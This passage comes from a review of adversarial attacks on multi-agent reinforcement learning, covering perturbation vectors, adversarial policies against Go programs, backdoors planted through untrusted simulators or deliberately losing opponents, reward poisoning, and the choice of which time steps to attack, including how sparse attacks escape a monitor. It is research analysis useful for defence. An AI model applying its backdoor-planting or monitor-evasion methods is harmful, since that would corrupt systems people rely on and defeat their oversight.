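Standen and colleagues distinguish two subtypes of observation perturbation by the size and location of the change. A patch attack alters a small area, possibly by a lot. In one example, the attacker controls the appearance of a square object of fixed size in the scene. A generalisation attack may alter the whole image by a large amount, but only in ways a person would easily adapt to, such as rotating it, swapping its colours or adding compression artefacts.

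They expect patch attacks to be less effective than unrestricted attacks of similar magnitude, but note that nobody has compared the two. The direction of the difference follows almost from logic alone, since an attacker who can alter the whole image can choose to alter just one patch. The size of the difference is still unknown.

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a direct comparison for generalisation attacks. It tests them on an agent playing Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a busy road. The agent's defence used a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to reconstruct the true picture from an altered one. The paper's attack, SHIFT, also uses a diffusion model, but to generate realistic false pictures. One version (SHIFT-O) changes details of the current scene, for example by deleting a pedestrian.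 The other (SHIFT-I) shows the agent an imaginary journey that is consistent from one picture to the next. An undefended agent scores about 34 when it is not attacked.

| Attack on the defended agent | Steps where the action changed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise, up to 15/255 per pixel (PGD) | 3.2% | 29.0 |
| Rotation by one degree | 26.9% | 27.2 |
| Small shift of the image | 22.1% | 26.8 |
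| SHIFT-O | 22.8% | 21.8 |
| SHIFT-I | 51.4% | 10.6 |

The rotation changed more of the agent's actions than SHIFT-O did, but lowered the agent's score far less. Many of the actions the rotation changed can't have mattered much, which again shows the difference between attack success and attack impact.

Sun and colleagues argue that earlier defences looked strong mainly because the usual attacks add bounded noise, which hardly ever changes what a picture means, such as where the pedestrians are. SHIFT also fits the two subtypes poorly. Deleting one pedestrian is local, like a patch, and the result looks natural, like a generalisation attack, but a person who saw only the altered picture would be fooled too. Attacker A does the same when it removes a nearby car from the sensor readings.

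SHIFT assumes an attacker who knows the policy and every defence and sees the true state in real time. Even this attacker has to trade continuity against closeness to the real scene. Making a pedestrian disappear between one picture and the next breaks continuity, while the imaginary journey stays continuous but drifts away from reality, so a single true picture could expose it. Sun and colleagues found no attack that changes the meaning of the scene, fits the agent's recent history and stays close to the real scene, so a defender may gain more from checking consistency over time than from filtering noise.

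Training against attacks has improved too. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, note that an attack of fixed strength can be harmless in an open field but make the task impossible on a narrow bridge. They adjust the strength at each state so that the agent can still obtain a chosen fraction of the gap between worst-case and normal reward. With intermediate fractions, the trained policies coped with a wide range of attack strengths and still performed well without an attack. In principle, the method can apply to altered dynamics as well as altered observations.

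### Altered messages and forged ones

Communication perturbation requires cooperating agents that exchange explicit messages. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) report the main experiment in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*. They trained communicating agents on their tasks with three methods, then picked one agent at random to be malicious. That agent kept acting as before, but a second network added a perturbation to each message it sent. Without access to the other agents' internals, the network learned to lower the team's reward while keeping each altered message close to the original.

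In a game where three predators hunt prey on a small grid, random disturbances had no obvious effect. Once the attacker had learned, the team's return fell by 40% in one version of the game and by 33% in a version that penalised failed catches. In a simulated traffic junction where cars choose between gas and brake, the success rate fell from 99.9% to 87.2% with up to five cars. With up to twenty cars and four junctions, it fell from 94.9% to 88.75%, but the margin was about seven points either way, so that drop could be chance.

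The researchers then built a filter to detect malicious messages and reconstruct the originals. It restored the small junction to 96.4%. But when they froze the filter and let the attacker learn again, the predators' return fell by about 30% in one version and 20% in the other. Training the filter against a growing collection of attackers helped somewhat, raising the expected return from 31.9 to 35.4 in the version with penalties. In the 2026 attacks by Standen and colleagues, the attacker also alters messages, and chooses which agent and which message to target.

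Malicious communication needs less access because the attacker sends a new message instead of intercepting one. The survey found two experiments. In Blumenkamp and colleagues' experiment, a self-interested agent sent messages to a cooperating team whose policy was already fixed. Qu and colleagues trained an adversary against a set of sensors that report to a central agent. Neither experiment tested a broadcast, in which one false message reaches every agent at once. Standen and colleagues expect broadcasts to be highly effective. This is still a guess, though it seems plausible for a false "crossing clear" message that reaches twenty cars together.

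### Opponents who only make legal moves

An attacker who uses natural adversarial examples doesn't tamper with anything. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) argue that this is the realistic case for many agents. A pedestrian can change what a self-driving car's camera records by moving about, but can't remove a building from the image. A trader can place orders that another trader's program will see, but can't edit other people's orders.

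The researchers tested the idea on simulated humanoid robots. In one game, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The runner had trained for at least 680 million time steps through self-play, in which agents practise against older versions of their opponents. The researchers trained a new blocker against this fixed runner for 20 million steps, without access to the runner's internals. The new blocker won 86% of games, against 47% for an ordinary one. It never stood up but lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched.

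To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner by replacing it with a fixed value. With this change, the runner did worse against an ordinary blocker, losing 78% of games, but won 99% against the adversarial blocker. The attack evidently worked through what the runner saw. Unfamiliarity doesn't explain the attack's success, since blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1% of games.

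Retraining the runner against this blocker cut the blocker's win rate to about 10%. The researchers then trained a fresh blocker against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first had, by lying where the runner would trip over it. They found this somewhat encouraging, because the new blocker had to interfere physically, whereas the first had only to confuse the runner. Such opponents may also be hard to detect. *Know Your Enemy* reports that standard classifiers, given one time step of the victim's observations, detected whether the victim faced an adversarial policy with at most about 71% accuracy.

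*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) reports attacks on the Go program KataGo, a much stronger victim than a simulated runner, which might lose simply because it is weak. The adversaries won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They don't play Go well, but they lure KataGo into serious blunders, notably with "cyclic" attacks, in which it fails to recognize that a ring-shaped group of its own stones is in danger. The attack worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn to carry it out unaided. The weakness persisted in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack.

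Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried three defences: training on hand-made positions, repeated rounds of training against new adversaries, and a different network architecture. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood new adversaries trained against the defended program. Most of the reliable new attacks were variants of the cyclic attack. The defended programs had apparently learned to recognise particular attacks without learning a defence that worked against new ones.

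### Are legal moves the weakest means of attack?

Standen and colleagues call natural adversarial examples the most feasible of the five vectors, but also the most difficult and the least effective. The claim about feasibility holds up well, because C needs only permission to drive and a Go player needs only a game against the agent.

The difficulty depends on how much the attacker can practise. Training one of Gleave and colleagues' adversaries took only about eight hours on four processor cores, but it required 20 million time steps against the victim. An attacker could not practise that much against a stranger's car on a public road, and would need a copy of the victim or something similar enough for the attack to transfer.

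The claim about effectiveness fits the Go results poorly. If legal moves already beat a superhuman program more than 97% of the time, a more direct attack could raise the win rate by less than three percentage points. The survey itself describes an extension of Gleave and colleagues' method to StarCraft II as highly effective. It also anticipated that better defences and better generalisation would counter such attacks, but neither had done so in Go as of 2024.

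There is evidence on the other side, though. When Gleave and colleagues moved to sumo wrestling, where a player who falls loses, the adversary knelt instead of lying down. This beat one victim 88% of the time, but did worse than ordinary opponents against two others. In a version with four-legged robots, which gave the adversary fewer joints to pose, its win rate was much lower still. The researchers had predicted this because an attacker who controls less of the victim's observation has fewer options.

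So the ranking may depend mostly on the environment. In a simulated junction where every car can only stop or go, C has few ways to behave strangely, and legal moves may well be the weakest means of attack. C would have many more ways to behave strangely on a real road. The survey reports no known test of all five vectors against the same victim and lists that comparison as future research.

The Go results also don't address a complication that matters for C, which is that even the best possible policy may be exploitable in a collaborative activity like driving. Gleave and colleagues chose games in which one side's gain is the other's loss for this reason. If C parks across the junction, every other driver will be late, however well they drive, so lost reward doesn't prove that their policy is flawed. A fairer test would compare the cars' losses with those of the best policy in the same traffic.

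### Kinds of attack, or kinds of access?

Many attacks fit more than one row of the table of vectors. For example, a car's observation may include a field for what other cars have reported, and changing that field is both a communication perturbation and an observation perturbation. Some training methods also treat sending a message as one of the sender's actions, so altering the message on its way out would be an action perturbation as well. B's attack could then have one label or three, depending on how somebody wrote the software.

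Standen and colleagues acknowledge these overlaps but keep communication as its own category because treating it separately reveals problems specific to groups of agents. For example, agents often invent their own messages, which may mean nothing to a person. An attacker who alters an image usually has to keep the change too small for people to notice, but one who alters such a message could replace all of it. In practice the attacker may have less freedom, because an automatic filter can still spot an odd message. Xue and colleagues' attacker kept its changes small for that reason.

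A sticker on the road is harder to classify. Xue and colleagues mention researchers who made self-driving cars steer into the opposite lane by putting a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection. The survey would treat this as an observation perturbation, since altering the scene is one way to alter what the agent perceives. But putting stickers on the road also changes the state of the world, just as C's driving does.

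The attacker's access reliably separates natural adversarial examples from perturbations. The fallen blocker could move only its own body, so it was a natural adversarial example. The sticker counts as one too if the environment's rules let the attacker place objects on the road, and as a perturbation if they don't. Prompt injection, where someone plants instructions in text that a language-model agent will read, raises much the same question. Another possible test is whether the victim could safely ignore the change. A car that ignored the sticker would stay in its lane, whereas a car that ignored C might hit it. This test fails for the fallen blocker, because the runner that couldn't see it won 99% of the time. By that standard the blocker was feeding the runner false observations, although every observation was accurate and the blocker made only legal moves.

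The line between altered and forged messages depends partly on trust. Standen and colleagues note that completely rewriting a message is close to malicious communication, except that the receiver trusts the source of the rewritten message. They therefore expect forgeries to be easier to stop. This holds for a stranger with a transmitter, whose messages lack a valid signature, but not for Xue and colleagues' attacker, which the survey lists under communication perturbation. That attacker is a member of the team and alters its own messages before sending them, so their signatures would be valid. Message verification would catch B and the stranger but not the team member. For a defender choosing safeguards, whether the sender is an insider may matter more than whether the message is new.

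The vectors therefore work better as descriptions of access than as exclusive categories. They don't specify how an attack causes harm. Gleave and colleagues' two blockers had identical access, but one confused the runner and the other tripped it. An attacker can also have several kinds of access at once. Standen and colleagues propose studying an opponent that makes legal moves while altering its victims' messages, although a formal model needs a separate definition of what each kind of access allows. A threat assessment for the junction should list everything an attacker can reach, not assign a single label.

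### What the attacker knows and wants

The survey also records each attack's information and objective. Information is what the attacker knows about the victim, coarsely labelled white-box, black-box or none. Lin and colleagues' attack is listed as white-box, but it used the victim's gradients only in its second step, altering the observation. The adversarial policy that chose the target actions needed only black-box access. Gleave and colleagues' attacker is listed as black-box but could query the victim without limit, a generous allowance. Sun and colleagues' attacker knew the defences as well as the policy, but the label doesn't cover knowledge of defences.

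The objective is what the attacker is trying to achieve, and the survey distinguishes four kinds:

- An untargeted attack aims to change the victim's behaviour in any way.
- A targeted attack aims to make the victim take a particular action.
- A state-based attack tries to steer the victim towards a particular situation, such as a car ending up in the wrong lane.
- A reward-based attack tries to lower the victim's reward or raise the attacker's own.

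Reward-based attacks are the most common, with 27 papers, followed by untargeted attacks with 15, state-based attacks with four and targeted attacks with three. Some papers appear under more than one heading, and a single attack can combine objectives. Lin and colleagues tried to lower the team's reward over a whole game by forcing a particular action at each step. The survey lists this attack as reward-based, which describes its purpose but not its method.

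Standen and colleagues cross objectives with vectors to find combinations that researchers have neglected. They report, for example, that nobody had studied untargeted communication perturbation, or natural adversarial examples that steer a victim towards a chosen state. Their own tables and lists cast some doubt on both gaps. They list an attack on communicating object recognisers as untargeted, though it comes from supervised learning, and they describe one natural adversarial example, a method called Failure Search, as state-based. Targeted message attacks seem more likely to have been neglected. At the junction, such an attack would alter one message so that a particular car goes when it should stop.

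## Stage: attacks in training, in deployment, and across both

Attacker D needs a label that the five vectors don't provide, because D altered the cars' training data before the cars were on the road. An attack's stage is the part of the system's life in which the attacker acts on the victim, even if the harm appears later. The stage can be training, when experience is still changing the policy, or deployment, when the policy is in use, or both.

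Tempo, the choice of time steps, can vary while the stage stays the same. *CS-GBA* (2026) describes an attack that alters 5% of a stored dataset so that a policy trained on it will respond to a hidden signal. In one test of the trained policy, the signal appears every N steps of an episode. Changing N would change the tempo but not the stage. Attackers must also choose when to tamper during training. The attack in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) has a limited tampering budget and uses it on states where the choice of action matters most.

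### What attackers alter during training

A learning agent improves its policy using records of what it observed, what it did, what reward it got and what happened next. An attacker can alter any of these.

Reward poisoning makes bad actions look good, or good ones bad. *Reward Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a small example in which two agents learn from a stored dataset. Each agent has two actions, and the attacker wants both to learn action 1. The first number in each cell is the first agent's reward.

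| | Second agent takes action 1 | Second agent takes action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First agent takes action 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| First agent takes action 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Action 1 is already better for each agent whatever the other does, so the attacker doesn't need to change anything. But an attacker who looks at one agent's records in isolation sees action 1 earning 3 or 1 and action 2 earning 2 or 0. Because these ranges overlap, this attacker would alter rewards unnecessarily. A defender who analyzed the records the same way would overestimate how much an attacker has to alter the rewards.

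An attacker can also change what happens after an agent chooses an action. Suppose a car in training chooses to stop, but the attacker makes it go and it crashes. The car's record now shows that stopping led to a crash.

A backdoor is a hidden response that a policy learns in training and produces only when a particular signal, the trigger, appears. One early method, TrojDRL, adds a coloured block to some training observations and raises the reward when the agent takes the attacker's chosen action. Ordinary poisoning often shows up as poor performance, but an agent with a backdoor can pass normal tests.

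### A backdoor planted by a simulator

Early backdoor attacks assumed that the attacker had extensive access, usually including the ability to change the victim's rewards. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who publishes a simulator and never sees the rewards. This setup is realistic for robotics, where common simulators receive actions and return states, and the user's own code computes the reward.

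Daze, an attack by Rathbun and colleagues, occasionally shows the agent a trigger. If the agent responds with the attacker's chosen action, the simulator ignores the action and returns the agent to the normal state, so obeying carries no penalty. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for several steps. Random actions work badly in almost any task worth learning, so the agent learns to obey. Rathbun and colleagues prove that, if random actions are never optimal, a policy that is optimal in the altered simulator always obeys the trigger and is also optimal in the original task.

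The experiments compared Daze with two attacks that can read and change rewards, on three standard simulated tasks and simulated versions of two robot tasks. In the three standard tasks, the trigger appeared at 1% of time steps.

| Task | Obeyed the trigger, Daze | Obeyed the trigger, better of the two rivals | Normal return, Daze | Normal return, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 20.3% | 1,627.8 | 1,736.3 |
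| Hopper | 94.1% | 25.6% | 2,321.5 | 2,085.4 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 65.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 99.8% | 226.7 | 238.4 |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 74.5% | 392.7 | 441.3 |

The poisoned agents performed nearly as well as the others when no trigger appeared. The comparison with the two rival attacks is less informative, because Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt both from tasks with a fixed list of actions. On four Atari games, which have such a list, one of the rivals succeeded every time and Daze succeeded between 97.6% and 99.9% of the time. The experiments therefore show that an attacker can succeed without access to rewards, but not that such access is useless.

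In the first three tasks, the trigger was an artificial flag added to the agent's state, which is easier to recognise than an object in a camera image. The two robot tasks used depth images. In Intersection, a wheeled robot has to cross the path of another without hitting it. Rathbun and colleagues moved the trained policy onto a real robot, which crossed safely without the trigger but accelerated into a collision when the trigger was present. They believe this was the first backdoor in a reinforcement learning agent to cause harmful behaviour on real hardware.

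Attacker D could work this way without touching the cars or their owner's computers. The attack would be difficult to detect because Daze's interference looks like the randomisation that developers often add to a simulator to make policies more robust. Defences that compare a suspect policy with clean data don't help if all the data came from the altered simulator. Rathbun and colleagues recommend simulators whose code the user can inspect, though they admit that inspection could miss the attack.

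### A backdoor planted by an opponent who loses on purpose

The attack in *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) needs even less access. The attacker supplies a ready-made opponent that makes only legal moves for the victim to train against. The opponent usually plays to win, but occasionally it does nothing for four steps as a trigger. If the victim responds with the sequence of actions the attacker wants, the opponent loses on purpose until the victim has gained a set amount of reward, so the victim learns that this response earns reward.

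In the Atari game Boxing, the attacker wanted the victim to freeze for four steps. When triggers had a 3% chance of starting, a victim with recurrent memory later froze in response to 91.3% of them. A new opponent could exploit the backdoor, using a separate network to decide when to pause. The victim's average return fell as the opponent spent more of the game on trigger moves.

| Share of time steps spent on trigger moves | Victim's average return |
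|---|---|
| 0% | 82.6 |
| 5% | 75.1 |
| 10% | 67.9 |
| 20% | 30.7 |
| 30% | 13.1 |

All five rows describe the same backdoor, planted at the same stage. They differ only in the attack rate in deployment, which determines whether the agent is slightly handicapped or badly defeated.

The attack was much weaker against victims without a recurrent memory, which saw only the ten latest frames. In Boxing, such a victim responded to 35.0% of triggers, and its return fell from 87.6 to 57.1 at the highest rate. Liu and colleagues describe the attack as hard to notice during training, but in Pong the victim's return against a normal opponent was 18.9 after clean training, 15.3 after training with the 3% setting and 12.2 with a 5% setting. An owner who knew what score to expect might well investigate. Further training did not remove the backdoor in a third game, Surround, where 128,000 steps against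 normal players only reduced the trigger's success from 83.2% to 69.5%.

### The same means at different stages

The lying-down blocker of Gleave and colleagues attacks a finished policy, while the losing opponent of Liu and colleagues attacks a policy still in training. Both rely on legal moves, so a classification has to list stage and means separately.

Liu and Lai (2023) make the same point about taking over actions in a theoretical paper, *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. They study an attacker who sits between a group of learning agents and their environment. The attacker can replace any agent's action before the environment receives it and any reward before the agent receives it. The attacker chooses a target policy and tries to make the agents learn it.

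Liu and Lai define an attack's cost as the number of replaced actions plus the total size of the changes to rewards, and its loss as the number of times an agent departs from the target policy. They call an attack efficient and successful if both grow more slowly than the total number of steps T, so that the average interference and the average number of departures per step shrink as T grows.

Even an attacker who knows everything about the environment can't always make agents follow a target policy with little interference by replacing actions alone. Altering rewards alone can also fail if the rewards must stay within their normal range. To keep interference low, the attacker must leave agents alone when they follow the target policy. But in some environments, that policy then gives an agent the worst expected reward available, and neither method can make every alternative look worse.

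Combining the two solves the problem. When an agent picks the target action, the attacker does nothing. When it picks any other action, the attacker substitutes the target action and sets the reward to zero. Disobedience now has no effect on the environment and earns nothing, so obeying is the agent's best option as long as the target action normally earns something. For m agents, the expected cost is at most

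2 · m · R(T) / R_min

where R(T) limits each agent's regret (here, the reward it loses by not having used the best fixed policy from the start) and R_min is the smallest average reward for a target action. If R(T) grows with the square root of T, training for a hundred times as many steps raises this limit on the cost only tenfold. The formula also has an awkward implication for defenders: agents that learn faster have lower regret, so the limit on the cost of corrupting them is lower too.

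Most of the means in the previous section can appear at either stage:

| Means | In training | In deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Action perturbation | Liu and Lai's attacker replaces the actions of learning agents | Lin and colleagues' attacker takes over one StarCraft unit |
| Observation perturbation | TrojDRL adds a coloured block to training observations | Attacker A alters a car's sensor readings |
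| Legal moves | Liu and colleagues' opponent loses on purpose | Attacker C drives legally but disruptively |

B could likewise alter messages while the cars were still learning to use them. But the independence is limited, because reward poisoning works only while an agent is learning. A fixed policy doesn't use the reward to choose its actions, so changing the reward signal doesn't affect its behaviour. None of the five vectors covers reward poisoning.

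### Three cases that test the division

Attacker D alters the training data, but the crash happens in deployment. Stage depends on when the attacker acts, so altering the data is a training-time attack, while putting the sticker on the road sign is a deployment-time attack. If D does both, the attack spans both stages. But D may not need to place the sticker, because anyone who knows about a backdoor can trigger it, as Liu and colleagues point out. A record of the attack should therefore list the planting and the triggering separately, each with its own means. They also need different remedies, since removing the sticker would prevent the next crash at that sign but leave the backdoor in every car.

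Attacks are harder to classify by stage when an agent keeps learning after release. Suppose the junction's cars upload their records every night and retrain on them. Attacker A alters a sensor reading on Monday morning, and by Tuesday the false reading has changed the policy. A's single act was an attack on both the cars in service and their training, so it belongs under both stages even if A knew nothing about the retraining. An attacker who overrides the brakes could do similar damage. If a car recorded the action it chose instead of the one carried out, it would learn that stopping causes crashes.

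Online adversarial training retrains a running agent on the attacks it meets. Standen and colleagues leave it out of their list of defences because the attacker could influence the data. They conclude that it has to be able to handle poisoned data before anyone can rely on it.

The third attacker prepares offline and then attacks live. Gleave and colleagues trained their blocker in advance. Liu and colleagues' attacker needs three components before it meets the victim: a policy for winning, a policy for losing, and a detector that works out what the victim has just done. This preparation trains only the attacker and leaves the victim unchanged, so the blocker's attack is still a deployment attack. Liu and colleagues' is a training attack because their attacker then joins the victim's training. The classification should still record preparation under the attacker's knowledge and resources,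 especially if it requires long practice against the real system, which the system's owner might notice.

The division between training and deployment works for these cases if an attack can belong to both stages and only acts that affect the victim count. It works less well when someone tampers with a policy after training but before deployment. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) describes one such attack, InfrectroRL, which plants a backdoor by editing a trained network's weights directly, without any training data.

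### Finer phases from research on world models

A finer list of phases comes from a survey of world models, which are learned models that predict how an environment will change in response to actions. An agent can use one to compare possible actions before choosing, or to practise in imagined situations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, list six life-cycle phases in which an attacker might act:

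- data collection
- pretraining
- fine-tuning
- deployment inference, when the model processes new inputs
- action execution
- online update, when the model learns from new experience

Persistence is recorded separately, including whether an attack's influence lasts for one step or many and whether it survives further training or a return to an earlier version of the model.

Their survey also has a second set of six, which it calls a six-stage lifecycle. These are functions of the system rather than periods of its life: taking in data, working out and remembering the current state, predicting what could follow, choosing a plan, carrying it out, and learning from the outcome. The first covers both stored datasets and live sensor readings, so it would include D's altered data and A's altered readings. Wang and colleagues assign each attack to the earliest function where the evidence shows something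 went wrong, and note its later effects separately.

The six phases are most useful for classifying attacks on an agent that keeps learning. Monday's false reading arrives during deployment inference but changes the policy in the "online update" phase. Two attacks in the survey show why it is important to identify which component learned from the bad data. The first, SWAAP, poisons the data used to fine-tune a world model, so the world model itself changes. In the second, the world model stays fixed but receives altered images, and a separate policy that trains on its predictions acquires a backdoor. Checking or replacing the world model would not remove that backdoor. Wang and colleagues found no demonstration of a full cycle, in which an attacked system's behaviour produces new bad data that corrupts it again.

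For D, the phases date the planting more exactly, and persistence records that the backdoor lasts until the trigger appears. But D still needs two entries, as in the simpler scheme. An attacker's offline preparation gets no phase, which seems right, since it doesn't affect the victim. InfrectroRL still fits no phase, because it occurs between fine-tuning and deployment inference.

The list also partly mixes stage with means. Deployment inference and action execution can happen within the same time step, and attacks on them differ in whether the attacker reaches the inputs or the actuators. For most purposes, training, release, deployment and online update would probably be enough, with data collection and fine-tuning as subdivisions of training.

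### What the 2023 survey loses by leaving training out

Standen and colleagues argue that concentrating on attacks during execution let them analyse the defence of a running agent better than broader surveys did. In the abstract of the 2025 version, they add that such attacks are complex because their effects spread over time and between agents. The first reason is sound, but the second also applies to training, where Liu and Lai's attacker works step by step on a group of agents whose actions affect one another.

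The main drawback of the classification is that it can make a backdoor look like another kind of attack. If D's sticker causes a crash, the survey's headings would describe it as an observation perturbation at a few time steps. The sticker would seem very efficient compared with A's attack, which alters the readings at every step. But most of D's work went into the training data, and the headings don't record that work. A comparison of attacks by tempo could therefore rank a backdoor above an attack on a clean policy without showing that the two attackers needed very different access.

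The omission is easy to fix, because the five vectors already describe many training-time attacks. The classification needs an entry for stage and additional channels for rewards, stored experience and the policy's weights. D's attack would then take two lines, one for the altered data in training and one for the altered road sign in deployment at the steps when the sticker was in view.

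## Tempo: which time steps are attacked

Tempo is a rule that maps the situation at a time step to a decision whether to attack, or to a probability of attacking. Standen and colleagues (2026) write it as a function Θ from states to numbers between 0 and 1. The attacker always interferes in state s if Θ(s) = 1 and never does if Θ(s) = 0. Attacker A alters a car's readings at every step, so its Θ is 1 in every state.

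Two attacks with the same average rate can have different tempos. Suppose an episode has twenty steps, and at five of them another car is about to enter the same square. One attacker interferes at every step with probability 0.25, and another interferes only at the five dangerous steps. Both have an average attack rate of 0.25. Suppose also that a wrong action reduces the reward by about 10 at a dangerous step and 0.01 elsewhere, and that every attack causes a wrong action but doesn't affect later steps. The first attacker then reduces the cars' total reward by about 12.5 on average, and the second reduces it by about 50.

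### Why an attacker would leave some steps alone

Attacking every step gives a defender more chances to notice. Suppose a monitor has a 1% chance of spotting each altered observation, independently of the rest. In a 400-step drive, an attacker who alters every observation escapes notice about 2% of the time, compared with about 45% for one who alters 80 observations and 99% for one who alters a single observation.

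Real monitors are unlikely to be that simple, and the pattern of an attack can also reveal it. In their 2023 survey, Standen and colleagues suggest that a defender who discovers an attack is periodic could use the period to find and remove later attacks. If a more selective attacker always strikes when a wrong action would be most harmful, the system's owner can similarly work out which steps those are and check the inputs more carefully there.

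Attacks also take computing time, since the attacker usually has to craft a new adversarial example for each altered observation. According to Schott and colleagues, Kos and Song showed in 2017 that perturbing observations less often can reduce this time and still be effective.

At many time steps, an attack hardly affects the agent's score. Lin and colleagues illustrate this in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* with Pong, a video game in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. When they perturbed the agent's observation at step 84, with the ball close to the paddle, the agent moved down instead of up and missed. At step 25, when the ball was far away, a perturbation made no difference to the score.

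### Four families of tempo rule

Standen and colleagues describe four ways of choosing the steps, which differ mainly in how much the attacker has to know or compute.

| Family | How the attacker chooses steps | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Follows a schedule, such as every step, every fourth step or one unbroken run of steps | A clock |
| Threshold | Measures the victim's preferences among its actions and attacks if the measure passes a set level | The victim's Q-values or action probabilities, or a good replica of its network |
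| Counterfactual | Simulates what would happen with and without an attack and compares the results | A model of the environment and a way to predict the victim's actions |
| Learnt | Trains a second agent to decide when to attack | A lot of practice against the victim or a copy of it |

An attack can use a sophisticated method to choose the agent's actions and still have a fixed tempo. In the "enchanting attack" of Lin and colleagues, the attacker tries to lure an agent into a chosen state. The attacker uses a model that predicts future video frames to plan a series of actions leading there, then crafts an adversarial example to induce the first action. After each step it plans again from the state the agent has reached, and it attacks at every step until the end of the plan. The attack reached its target more than 70% of the time within 40 steps in three of five Atari games. It did worse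 in the other two, where randomly moving enemies made the future harder to predict.

### What the threshold measures respond to

Most published variants belong to the threshold family. Standen and colleagues list six measures, all computed from the victim's Q-values at the current step.

To see how they differ, suppose a car can keep going, ease off or brake hard. At step 1 the road is empty, and all three actions are about equally good. At step 2 a lorry is close behind, so braking hard would cause a crash, but the other two actions are fine. At step 3 a pedestrian is in the road, and braking hard is the only good action. The Q-values below are listed from the best action to the worst.

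| Measure | Formula | Step 1: (5, 4.9, 4.8) | Step 2: (5, 4.9, 0) | Step 3: (5, 1, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest minus smallest | max(Q) − min(Q) | 0.2 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Largest minus second largest | max(Q) − second max(Q) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 4 |
| Largest value | max(Q) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ratio of extremes | max(Q) / (1 + min(Q)) | 0.86 | 5 | 3.33 |
| Skew | 3 · (mean(Q) − median(Q)) / σ(Q) | 0 | −2.06 | 1.74 |
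| Variance | σ(Q), the standard deviation | 0.08 | 2.33 | 2.01 |

The first two measures rank steps 2 and 3 differently. Step 2 scores slightly higher on largest minus smallest, but step 3 scores much higher on largest minus second largest, which doesn't distinguish step 2 from the empty road.

The two measures disagree because they rest on different assumptions about the attacker's control over the replacement action. Largest minus smallest is the loss if the attacker can force the worst action, so it suits a targeted attack, which at step 2 would make the car brake hard in front of the lorry. Largest minus second largest is the smallest loss that any change of action can cause, so it suits an attacker who can change the action but can't choose the new one. At step 2 this attacker may only get the car to ease off, for a loss of 0.1, whereas at step 3 every change causes a loss of at least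 4. If the replacement were random, the average loss would be 2.55 at step 2 and 4.25 at step 3, so an attacker without control should prefer step 3.

The other measures are less closely tied to what the attacker can do. The largest value shows how well things are going for the victim, so an attacker who uses it assumes that a victim with a lot to lose can lose it through one wrong action. All three steps tie on this measure, although a wrong action on the empty road does the victim almost no harm. An attacker who uses the ratio also assumes that they can force the worst action, but the ratio is erratic when Q-values are negative, as they are at a junction where every reward is a penalty. If the best action has a Q-value of −0.5 and the worst falls from −0.9 to −1.1, the ratio jumps from −5 to 5.

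Variance measures how spread out the values are, without assuming any particular replacement. Skew is high when one action is much better than the rest, as at step 3. Standen and colleagues call this measure "negative skew", which suggests the opposite sign. With the sign reversed, the measure would select step 2, where one action is much worse than the rest.

Most of these differences disappear when the only actions are stop and go. The second-largest value is then also the smallest, so the first two measures are identical, and the standard deviation is always half the gap. The mean of two numbers is also their median, so the skew is always zero and can't distinguish an empty crossing from a crowded one.

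The original rule in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* also differs slightly from the simplified version in the table. For agents that output action probabilities, Lin and colleagues subtract the smallest probability from the largest. For agents that output Q-values, they first turn the values into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its Q-value, and then subtract. The scores are about 0.07 for step 1, 0.52 for step 2 and 0.96 for step 3. Step 3 now has the highest score because at step 2 the two good actions share nearly all the probability.

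This order depends on the units of reward. If the designer divided every reward by 100, the best action at each step would stay the same, but the softmax version would put step 2 slightly ahead. Lin and colleagues crafted each perturbation to make the victim take its least preferred action, which is the kind of attack that largest minus smallest assumes. For such an attacker, the simplified measure arguably fits better than the original.

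Li, Pan and Cambria (2022) note in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* that some published attacks follow the opposite rule, acting only when the variance of the Q-values is low, to be stealthy. Of the three steps, this rule would select the empty road. The action there is probably easy to change, and the change would look unremarkable, but it would do almost no harm. Tuning an attack for success rather than impact can therefore lead to the opposite choice of steps.

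All six measures also evaluate each step separately. A Q-value is the expected return if the agent acts well afterwards, so the gap between two Q-values is the return lost when a single mistake is followed by a good recovery. If the attacker also prevents the recovery, the total loss can be far larger than the gap at the first attacked step.

### From every step to a handful

Huang and colleagues' attacks in 2017 perturbed the observation at every step. The same year, Kos and Song tried a sparser schedule in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, perturbing one frame in every N. They also tried a threshold rule, which attacks when the agent's estimate of its future reward is high. Their periodic attack still had to alter about 120 observations per episode to affect performance, according to Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against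 Deep Reinforcement Learning*. (This is not the team behind SHIFT.)

Lin and colleagues, also in 2017, wrote the timing problem down formally. The agent receives the altered observation

s_t + b_t · δ_t

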